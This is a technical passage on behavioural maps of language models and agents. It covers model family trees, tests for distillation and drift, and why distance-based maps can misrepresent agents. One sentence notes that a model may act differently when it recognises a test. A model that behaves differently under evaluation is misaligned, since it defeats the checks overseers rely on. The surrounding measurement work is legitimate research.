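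*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses behaviour to build a family tree of many models, most of them with public weights. As Qiao and colleagues describe it, the method compresses each model's responses into a short vector, keeping the distance between any two vectors within fixed multiples of the difference in the models' behaviour. It then reconstructs the tree from these distances.

A good fit to a tree doesn't prove shared ancestry. If all models were equally far apart, the distances would fit a tree perfectly, with one branch for each model and no two models more closely related than any others. Qiao and colleagues found that their distances differed from those on a tree by an average of only 1.5% of the largest distance, but several groups on their tree contained recent models from different companies.

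They also report that newer models tend to be closer to models from other families. With the three additional embedding models, the correlation between a model's release date and its average distance to other families ranged from −0.52 to −0.55. They describe this as evidence that models are becoming more alike, but note that it doesn't identify the cause.

This kind of trend can appear without any convergence. Suppose five companies release one model each, in 2019, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and behaviour moves 1 unit per year along a straight line. The 2019 model is 5.5 units from the others on average, while the later models average between 2.25 and 3.25. The correlation between release date and average distance is −0.79 because the 2019 model is far from the four newer ones.

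The real collection has a similar imbalance. GPT-2, from 2019, is more than three years older than the next model, and almost all the rest date from 2024 to 2026. It is also much further from the other models on the map than they are from each other. A better test of convergence would compare models that different companies released at about the same time, and check whether the gaps between them shrink from year to year.

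Even if the convergence on these prompts is real, it could come from both models becoming more accurate, because many of the prompts have a correct answer. If two models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right, and so agree, on 36% of the questions. If their accuracy rises to 90%, both are right on 81%.

Qiao and colleagues prove that two models can become similar without either copying the other. It is enough that their training aims at similar responses, that each model learns its target well, and that training covers the relevant prompts. Let η be the average difference between the two targets. Let ε be the average KL divergence from a target to the model that learned it, and let κ be the most by which a prompt can be more common in use than in training. Then

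average difference between the models ≤ η + √(κ₁ε₁/2) + √(κ₂ε₂/2).

The differences here range from 0 to 1, so the formula is informative only when the learning errors are tiny. If κ is 1, an error of 2 nats for a whole response makes one square root equal to 1, so the formula allows the models to differ completely. Responses can contain hundreds of tokens, so real errors could easily be that large. The theorem explains how similarity can arise, but it doesn't show that the 32 models became similar this way.

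### Ancestry, copying or a shared solution

Suppose two refund agents look up an order a second time before paying. They may run on the same base model, or one developer may have trained its model on the other's records. The developers may have discovered separately that double-checking prevents mistakes, or both agents' harnesses may require it. Any of these causes would make the agents appear closer together on the map.

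Counting only optional tools doesn't fully solve this problem. If one successful agent skips the second lookup, the lookup counts as optional, and all the careful agents appear to share a habit. Arbitrary choices and unusual mistakes are better evidence of a connection because agents are less likely to arrive at them independently.

Yang and colleagues found that when both models failed a task, Kimi-K2 ordered its calls and handled retries more like Claude (0.83) than like GPT-5 (0.58), but its choices of optional tools were slightly closer to GPT-5's (0.39) than to Claude's (0.36). On tasks that both models completed, its choices of optional tools were far closer to Claude's (0.66) than to GPT-5's (0.14).

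A harness can also make unrelated models resemble each other. In a test with only 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues moved GPT-5 and Claude from a simple harness to OpenHands, which tells agents to combine actions and use efficient tools. The models' agreement on optional tools rose from 21% to 76%. A test for distillation should therefore compare models in the same harness, preferably one with few instructions. Even then, a strong resemblance is only a reason to look for other evidence of copying, such as training records.

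### Detecting change over time

A map can also show whether an agent has changed. Separate maps for each date are hard to compare, since each may be rotated or flipped relative to the others. In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2026) avoid this by plotting each agent on each date as a separate point on one DKPS map. With 99 agents and 14 dates, the map has 1,386 points. An agent's displacement is the distance between its points on two dates.

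To separate real change from random variation in the answers, Bridgeford and Helm use a *permutation test*, which works as follows for one agent and two dates:

1. Measure the agent's displacement.
2. Pool its answers to each question from both dates, shuffle them, and divide them into two new groups.
3. Place the two groups on the map, keeping the original axes fixed, and measure the distance between them.
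4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and count how often the distance is at least as large as the real displacement.

The p-value is the share of all possible regroupings of the answers that differ at least as much as the two dates did. Suppose an agent answers one yes/no question four times on each date, with four yeses on the first date and four noes on the second. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them put all the yeses in one group and all the noes in the other. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the second date had one yes and three noes, the p-value would be 10/70, or about 0.14, and the change could easily be due to chance.

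In simulations, the test detected real changes almost as well as a method that used knowledge of how the data were generated. But its false alarm rate was 5% to 10%, with a threshold meant to keep it at 5%. Shuffling one agent's answers also disturbs the map it shares with the others, which makes it harder to calculate what chance alone would produce. Collecting more answers reduces the problem. Using separate answers to make the map and to run the test brings the false alarm rate close to 5%, but makes real changes somewhat harder to detect.

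Bridgeford and Helm applied the method to 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each agent used the same language model, Ministral 8B, with a database of one real member's Twitter posts. For every question, the agent received the two most relevant posts up to a given date and answered as that member. The dates were the ends of the first and third quarters of each year from 2018 to 2024.

The agents answered 100 questions on each of three topics, 25 times per date. The public health questions were expected to show changes connected with the COVID-19 pandemic. The general politics questions were expected to show ordinary political change as well, and the questions about candy and chocolate were a check for changes in writing style or faults in the method.

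The researchers ranked the 13 intervals between dates by how far the agents moved on average, then tested whether the largest movements came closest to April 2021, the middle of the pandemic's first two years.

| Questions | Kendall's rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Public health** | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| **General politics** | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| **Candy and chocolate** | 0.01 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.51 means that about three-quarters of the pairs of intervals were in the expected order. The public health result is unlikely to be chance, and the lack of a pattern for chocolate is evidence against a general fault in the method. The contrast with politics is much weaker evidence because, with only 13 intervals, chance typically shifts a correlation of this kind by about 0.21, which is more than the gap between 0.51 and 0.34.

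The agents' answers changed to some extent on all three topics, including chocolate. Some individual detections must be false alarms. Testing 99 agents over 13 intervals means 1,287 tests per topic, so a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% would produce about 64 to 129 detections even if no agent had changed. The timing of the movements across the whole group is therefore more convincing than any one agent's result.

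Bridgeford and Helm also designed a test that takes much less computing and applies to groups, such as all the Republicans. It randomly swaps the two dates for some members and checks whether the actual overall difference between the dates is larger than the differences these swaps usually produce. In simulations, its false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%. For the members of Congress, its results broadly matched the combined results of the individual tests.

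Neither test identifies the cause of a change. Here the language model stayed the same, so the changes must have come mainly from the posts it received. But an agent could move because a member's opinion on public health had changed, or because the member had started posting about masks and vaccines instead of hospital funding. With a commercial agent, the cause could also be a new model, a new tool or a change in the websites it reads. An investigator could narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time, if the supplier allows it. Continuous monitoring requires a definition of normal behaviour. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows that a baseline that moves with the population can miss gradual change.

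## Where distances between points misrepresent agents

A shop that is about to lose its refund agent might find the nearest other agent on a behavioural map and switch to it. The reasoning is that if two agents are close together, we can treat them alike. This takes several things for granted:

- The probes include the inputs on which the agents differ.
- Serious differences add more to the distance than trivial ones.
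- Each agent behaves consistently enough to have a single position.
- The differences between agents fit together the way distances between points do.
- Everything that matters about a pair of agents depends on how far apart they are.
- The picture that people look at shows the distances correctly.

Any of these can be false, although most of them have a good defence or a partial remedy.

### Rare differences

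Suppose two refund agents differ on one customer request in 1,000. If we compare them on 1,000 random requests, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that we miss the difference and the two agents look identical. With 3,000 requests, the chance falls to 5%.

The same arithmetic does limit how often the agents can differ. If they agree on 3,000 random requests, they probably differ on fewer than one in 1,000, because a higher rate would have caused at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time. For a shop that gets 500 requests a week, that is at most about one different decision a fortnight. That rate may be acceptable if the decision is about a pair of shoes, but not if it lets a caller copy the customer database. Lowering the limit to one request in a million would require about three million random requests without a disagreement.

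The limit also assumes that the probes come from the same pool as the requests the agent will receive. But fraudsters choose their requests, so a weakness that shows up in one random request out of a million could show up in every request from someone who has discovered it. Maps made from recorded trajectories, such as those of Fujikawa and colleagues, have a similar gap. Writing probes for a particular rare case is a better way to check for it than adding more random ones.

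### Serious differences that look small

Most maps average over probes, so a rare difference between agents may barely affect the distance even if the probes include it. Suppose two agents give opposite answers to one probe in 1,000 and identical answers to the rest. Their DKPS distance is the square root of 1/1,000, or about 0.03. If two other agents' probabilities of saying yes differ by 0.1 on every probe, their distance is 0.1. If the single probe is about deleting a customer's records and the small differences are about offering discounts, the more serious difference produces a distance about a third as large.

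We could use the largest difference on any probe instead of the average, which gives 1 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. But the largest difference is very sensitive to chance. Suppose two identical agents say yes to every probe half the time, and each answers 1,000 probes ten times. There is a 92% chance that their observed rates of saying yes will differ by at least 0.7 on at least one probe. Repeating the probes with the largest differences would show that most of these differences arose by chance.

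Another remedy is to weight the probes. If the probe about deleting records counts as much as the other 999 together, the distance between the first pair rises from 0.03 to 0.71. This works only if the mapmaker knows in advance which probes test for serious differences. An easier option is to publish the probes with the largest differences alongside the distance, so that readers can judge how serious those differences are.

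Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so in a map made from them, a single text with an extremely low probability under one model can outweigh thousands of others. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* therefore raises the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods to a common floor for its 1,018 models. This stops a few texts from dominating the map, but it also shrinks some of the largest differences between models.

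### Agents that vary

An agent may not behave in one characteristic way. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, examined 9,191 attempts by six agents to fix software problems. They described each attempt by 12 features, such as the number of steps and how often errors occurred. They then trained a program to predict success from these features and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered each prediction.

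Two attempts counted as similar if the same features pushed their predictions in the same directions. The table gives the average cosine similarity between an agent's attempts, where 1 is the maximum. It leaves out GPT-4o, which had three or more attempts on only four tasks.

| Agent | All attempts | Attempts at the same task |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 0.766 | 0.564 |
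| **Llama 405B** | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| **Llama 70B** | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| **Llama 8B** | 0.086 | 0.319 |

The Llama agents were moderately consistent when they repeated a task, but showed almost no consistency across tasks. Some of their attempts were short with few errors, some were long and wandering, and others had a few very wordy steps. The short, clean attempts averaged 21 steps and the wandering ones 104. An agent that produces equal numbers of these two kinds averages about 62 steps, though few of its attempts may be close to that length.

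The contrast between the Claude and Llama agents is less certain than it looks in the table. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap between the two groups disappeared. The large gap therefore depends on the program that predicted success, which was only moderately accurate. The Llama agents also shared a harness, which might explain some of their behaviour, and all six models are now old.

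An agent can vary from task to task and still have a definite position on the map. DKPS keeps a separate row for each question, so it can place an agent that is careful with refunds but careless with addresses. Such variation becomes a problem on maps that average features over many tasks.

Variation between runs of the same probe is harder to deal with. Gonuguntla's controls showed that a model can depart from its own recorded run at the next step, so a single run isn't enough to determine an agent's position.

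The best remedy is to compare the distance between two agents with the distance between repeated runs of the same agent. Suppose a run of agent A and a run of agent B are typically 0.32 apart. If two runs of A are typically 0.30 apart, then by this measure replacing A with B changes little more than running A again. If two runs of A are typically only 0.05 apart, 0.32 is a large difference.

A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, and repeating the test would not reveal this.

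### Similarity that does not behave like distance

Distances obey three rules. The distance from a point to itself is zero, the distance between two points is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly (the *triangle inequality*). Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people's judgements of similarity don't reliably follow these rules.

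The evidence is strongest that similarity can depend on the direction of comparison. Tversky asked two groups of 77 people to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, reversing the order of each pair for the second group. On average, people rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. In another group, 66 of 69 people preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse.

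The effect also appears when people compare letters. In another experiment, people briefly saw two letters, one of which was a standard they knew in advance, and said whether the two were the same. They wrongly said "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter fitted inside the standard, as F fits inside E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard fitted inside the other letter.

Tversky explained this by treating each thing as a set of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is, then the similarity of a to b is

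S(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A but not B) − β f(B but not A).

People concentrate on the thing they are comparing to something else, so the features only it has count more, and α is larger than β. Suppose a basic agent handles refunds and exchanges, and an advanced agent handles both plus six other jobs. If each job counts as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the basic agent's similarity to the advanced one is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, while the advanced agent's similarity to the basic one is 2 − 3 = −1.

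The advanced agent can take over all of the basic agent's work, but the basic agent can take over only a quarter of the advanced agent's. A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which agent can safely replace the other. The shop can solve this by also recording what share of each agent's work the other can do.

For the triangle inequality, Tversky offered only an example. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, tested this properly. They assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, so that S = e^(−d). The triangle inequality then becomes

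S(a, c) ≥ S(a, b) × S(b, c).

If Jamaica and Cuba have a similarity of 0.8, and so do Cuba and Russia, then Jamaica and Russia must have a similarity of at least 0.64. The researchers analysed country ratings from 191 people, and 41% of them broke this rule for these three countries. Random ratings would break it 25% of the time. The rate was significantly above 25% for 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 sets of other things, such as razor, knife and fork.

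Yearsley and colleagues chose sets they expected to break the rule, so the experiment shows that violations happen but not how common they are. The result also depends on the assumed formula. If similarity instead falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, the rule is weaker and some of the violations disappear.

A map that applies one formula to the same probes for every pair avoids the problem with Jamaica, where one comparison depends on geography and another on politics. The problem returns if different pairs are compared on different tasks, as happens when we compare agents only on tasks that both completed. Suppose A and B share only refund tasks and behave identically on them, B and C share only exchanges and also behave identically, and A and C share only complaints and behave in opposite ways. The distance is then 0 between A and B, 0 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. No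 map can show all three distances, because A and C would both have to be at the same point as B but also 1 apart.

In some comparisons with Claude, Yang and colleagues used only tasks that both models had completed. That is reasonable for comparing one pair at a time, but the shared tasks can differ between pairs, so the scores may not be consistent enough to place all the models on one map. The same problem could arise if a language model judges similarity by tone for one pair and by accuracy for another.

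### Differences that fit no arrangement of points

Some differences satisfy all three rules but still can't be shown accurately on a map. Suppose a standard refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and replies. Agents K, L and M do the same, except that each replaces a different step with a question to the customer. If we count the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, the standard agent is 1 edit away from each of K, L and M, which are 2 edits away from each other.

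To be 1 away from both K and L, the standard agent has to be exactly halfway between them. It also has to be halfway between K and M, which would put L and M at the same point, although they are 2 apart. The same argument holds in any *Euclidean* space (one with ordinary straight-line distances), so adding dimensions doesn't help.

Family trees have the same problem. Three models fine-tuned from one base model are each one step from the base and two steps from each other, and no arrangement of points in Euclidean space matches all of these distances. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2019) gives road distances between cities as another example of non-Euclidean distances.

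The problem shows up in classical multidimensional scaling as a negative eigenvalue. For the standard agent and K, L and M, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and −0.25. Each eigenvalue should be the sum of the agents' squared coordinates on one dimension, so none should be negative. Analysts usually drop the negative eigenvalues. Here that puts K, L and M at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2 and the standard agent at its centre, 1.15 from each of them instead of 1.

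DKPS avoids this problem because it calculates straight-line distances between tables of numbers, so points with exactly those distances already exist. Maps made from log-likelihood vectors have the same advantage.

But a small change to the formula can prevent an exact fit. Suppose there are three yes/no probes, the standard agent says no to all of them, and K, L and M each say yes to a different one. DKPS averages the squared differences and then takes the root, which gives distances of 0.58 and 0.82. Four points can be placed at exactly these distances in three dimensions. Averaging the plain differences instead gives 1/3 and 2/3, which are in the same proportion as the edit counts and can't be matched exactly in any number of dimensions. Qiao and colleagues averaged plain distances over their prompts, so their distances may not fit exactly either.

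*Neuc-MDS* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists KL divergence among the common measures that aren't Euclidean. As with the coins earlier, it depends on the order of comparison. Averaging the two directions removes that dependence, but the direct distance between two agents can still be longer than the route through a third, which is impossible in Euclidean space. Suppose three agents ask the user before acting 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The averaged KL divergence is 0.44 nats between the first two and between the last two, but 1.76 nats between the first and last, twice the total through the middle agent.

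Taking square roots puts these three agents exactly on a line, which makes sense because squared distance on log-likelihood maps approximates KL divergence. But this doesn't always work. For agents that ask 50%, 90% and 99% of the time, the square roots are 0.66 between the first two, 0.33 between the last two and 1.06 between the first and last, which is still more than the other two combined.

When there are many negative eigenvalues, adding dimensions can make a classical map worse. *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?* (2021) shows that the error first falls and eventually rises as dimensions are added. Deng and colleagues explain this by splitting the squared error into four times the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues, four times the square of their sum, and a remainder that is never negative.

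Suppose the eigenvalues are 5, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and −1. A one-dimensional map keeps only the 5. The dropped values sum to 0 and their squares sum to 6, so the first two parts of the error total 24 + 0 = 24. A four-dimensional map drops only the zero and the negative values. These sum to −3 and their squares sum to 3, so the same two parts total 12 + 36 = 48. When the small positive eigenvalues are dropped along with the negative ones, they cancel out in the sum. Keeping all the positive eigenvalues and dropping the negative ones tends to place the agents too far apart.

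Deng and colleagues keep some of the negative eigenvalues as extra dimensions whose squared differences are subtracted instead of added. For the standard agent and K, the ordinary dimensions give a squared distance of 1.33 and the extra one gives 0.33, so the result is exactly 1. But nobody can read such a map by eye, because two agents at different points can have a squared distance that is zero or negative. They suggest that one should probably give up the idea of distance in these spaces.

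Small negative eigenvalues do little harm, and they can also come from random variation. A mapmaker who starts from edit counts or KL divergences should report how large the negative eigenvalues are. If they are large, choosing a different measure is safer than adding dimensions.

### Who beats whom

When agents compete, the most important fact about a pair may be which one wins. The distance between them can't show this because it is the same in both directions. Adding a score for overall strength doesn't always help. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no ranking predicts every winner.

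*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined results from programs that play the board game Go, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and the program Zen. The first AlphaGo version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. It picked the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

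Balduzzi and colleagues gave each player two more numbers, and the new system got all three winners right. Extra numbers always make it easier to match known results, but these two can represent a cycle, which a single rating can't.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, study a simple version of this idea, the *disc game*. Each player i has two coordinates, u_i and v_i, and

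log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = u_i v_j − v_i u_j.

Two maps with identical distances between agents can have different winners. Suppose rock is at (2, 0), scissors at (−1, 1.73) and paper at (−1, −1.73). The three points are equally far apart, and the formula gives each one a 97% chance of beating the next. If we move all three points 3 units to the right, the distances stay the same, but the cycle becomes a ranking in which paper beats both of the others and rock beats scissors.

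Bertrand and colleagues prove that the players form a cycle if the point (0, 0) is inside the group and a ranking if it is outside. *Disc Game Dynamics (2025)* adds that players along any straight line form a ranking. A map can therefore record who beats whom, but readers have to work this out from the coordinates. A DKPS map isn't suitable for this, because its zero point is the centre of the group and the map doesn't use game results.

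Cycles may be uncommon enough to ignore in many games. Bertrand and colleagues note that, for many players, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of cycles. If so, cycles are rare among the best and worst players and common in the middle. Their tests on nine games supported this shape.

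Rankings also mispredict some results between language models. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play poker, with 20,000 hands for each pair. GPT-5 mini lost the most money overall, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. This doesn't prove there was a cycle, because the ranking counted money rather than matches, and a player can win most matches narrowly while losing a few heavily.

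These problems don't matter much for agents that never compete, such as one that handles refunds. For agents that negotiate, bid or defend a network against attackers, the results of each pairing are a better guide than a map.

### What a flat picture shows

Even correct distances between agents may be impossible to show on a flat page. Suppose ten specialist agents each say yes to probes on their own topic and no to probes on the other nine specialists' topics. Any two specialists disagree on two topics out of ten, so every pair is 0.45 apart. At most three points can be equally far apart on a flat page, and ten need nine dimensions. Any flat map will therefore place some specialists closer together than others, although every pair is equally alike.

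All nine dimensions have the same eigenvalue, so classical scaling doesn't help to choose which two to draw, and any two capture only 22% of the variation. Real collections are usually less extreme, but even the map of 1,018 language models needs dozens of dimensions to capture most of its variation.

That map's published pictures use t-SNE, which works in three steps:

1. For each agent, turn its distances to the others into probabilities, which are high for near agents and almost zero for distant ones.
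2. Calculate similar probabilities from the positions of the points on the page.
3. Move the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible, as measured by KL divergence.

A setting called *perplexity* controls roughly how many neighbours count for each agent, and was 30 for the map of 1,018 models. Because KL divergence depends on the order of comparison, the method penalises separating two true neighbours much more than placing two unrelated agents side by side. Close groups therefore tend to stay together, but agents that appear close on the map may not be true neighbours.

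The sizes of the groups can also mislead. The method sets a separate scale for each agent, so a group of near-identical models may take up as much room as a varied one. Running the method again from a different random start can rearrange the groups.

A plot of the first two dimensions from classical scaling is less flexible but easier to interpret. If the original distances are Euclidean, leaving out dimensions can only shrink them, so two agents are at least as far apart as the plot shows, and agents that look close may differ in a dimension it leaves out. Readers can interpret distances this way only if both axes have the same scale. Fujikawa and colleagues scaled the axes separately in their plot of harness changes, so readers can't judge the lengths and angles of its arrows by eye. The researchers calculated both in the full space.

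They were equally careful with each model's nearest neighbours, which they found from the original coordinates before marking some of them on a t-SNE plot of their 100 models. Even in the original space, though, models behave less alike the farther apart they are.

A mapmaker can check a map by counting how many of each agent's five nearest neighbours in the original space are also among its five nearest on the map. Someone choosing a replacement for an agent needs the list of its neighbours in the original space, with their distances. For each of the ten specialists, the other nine would be tied for nearest on that list.
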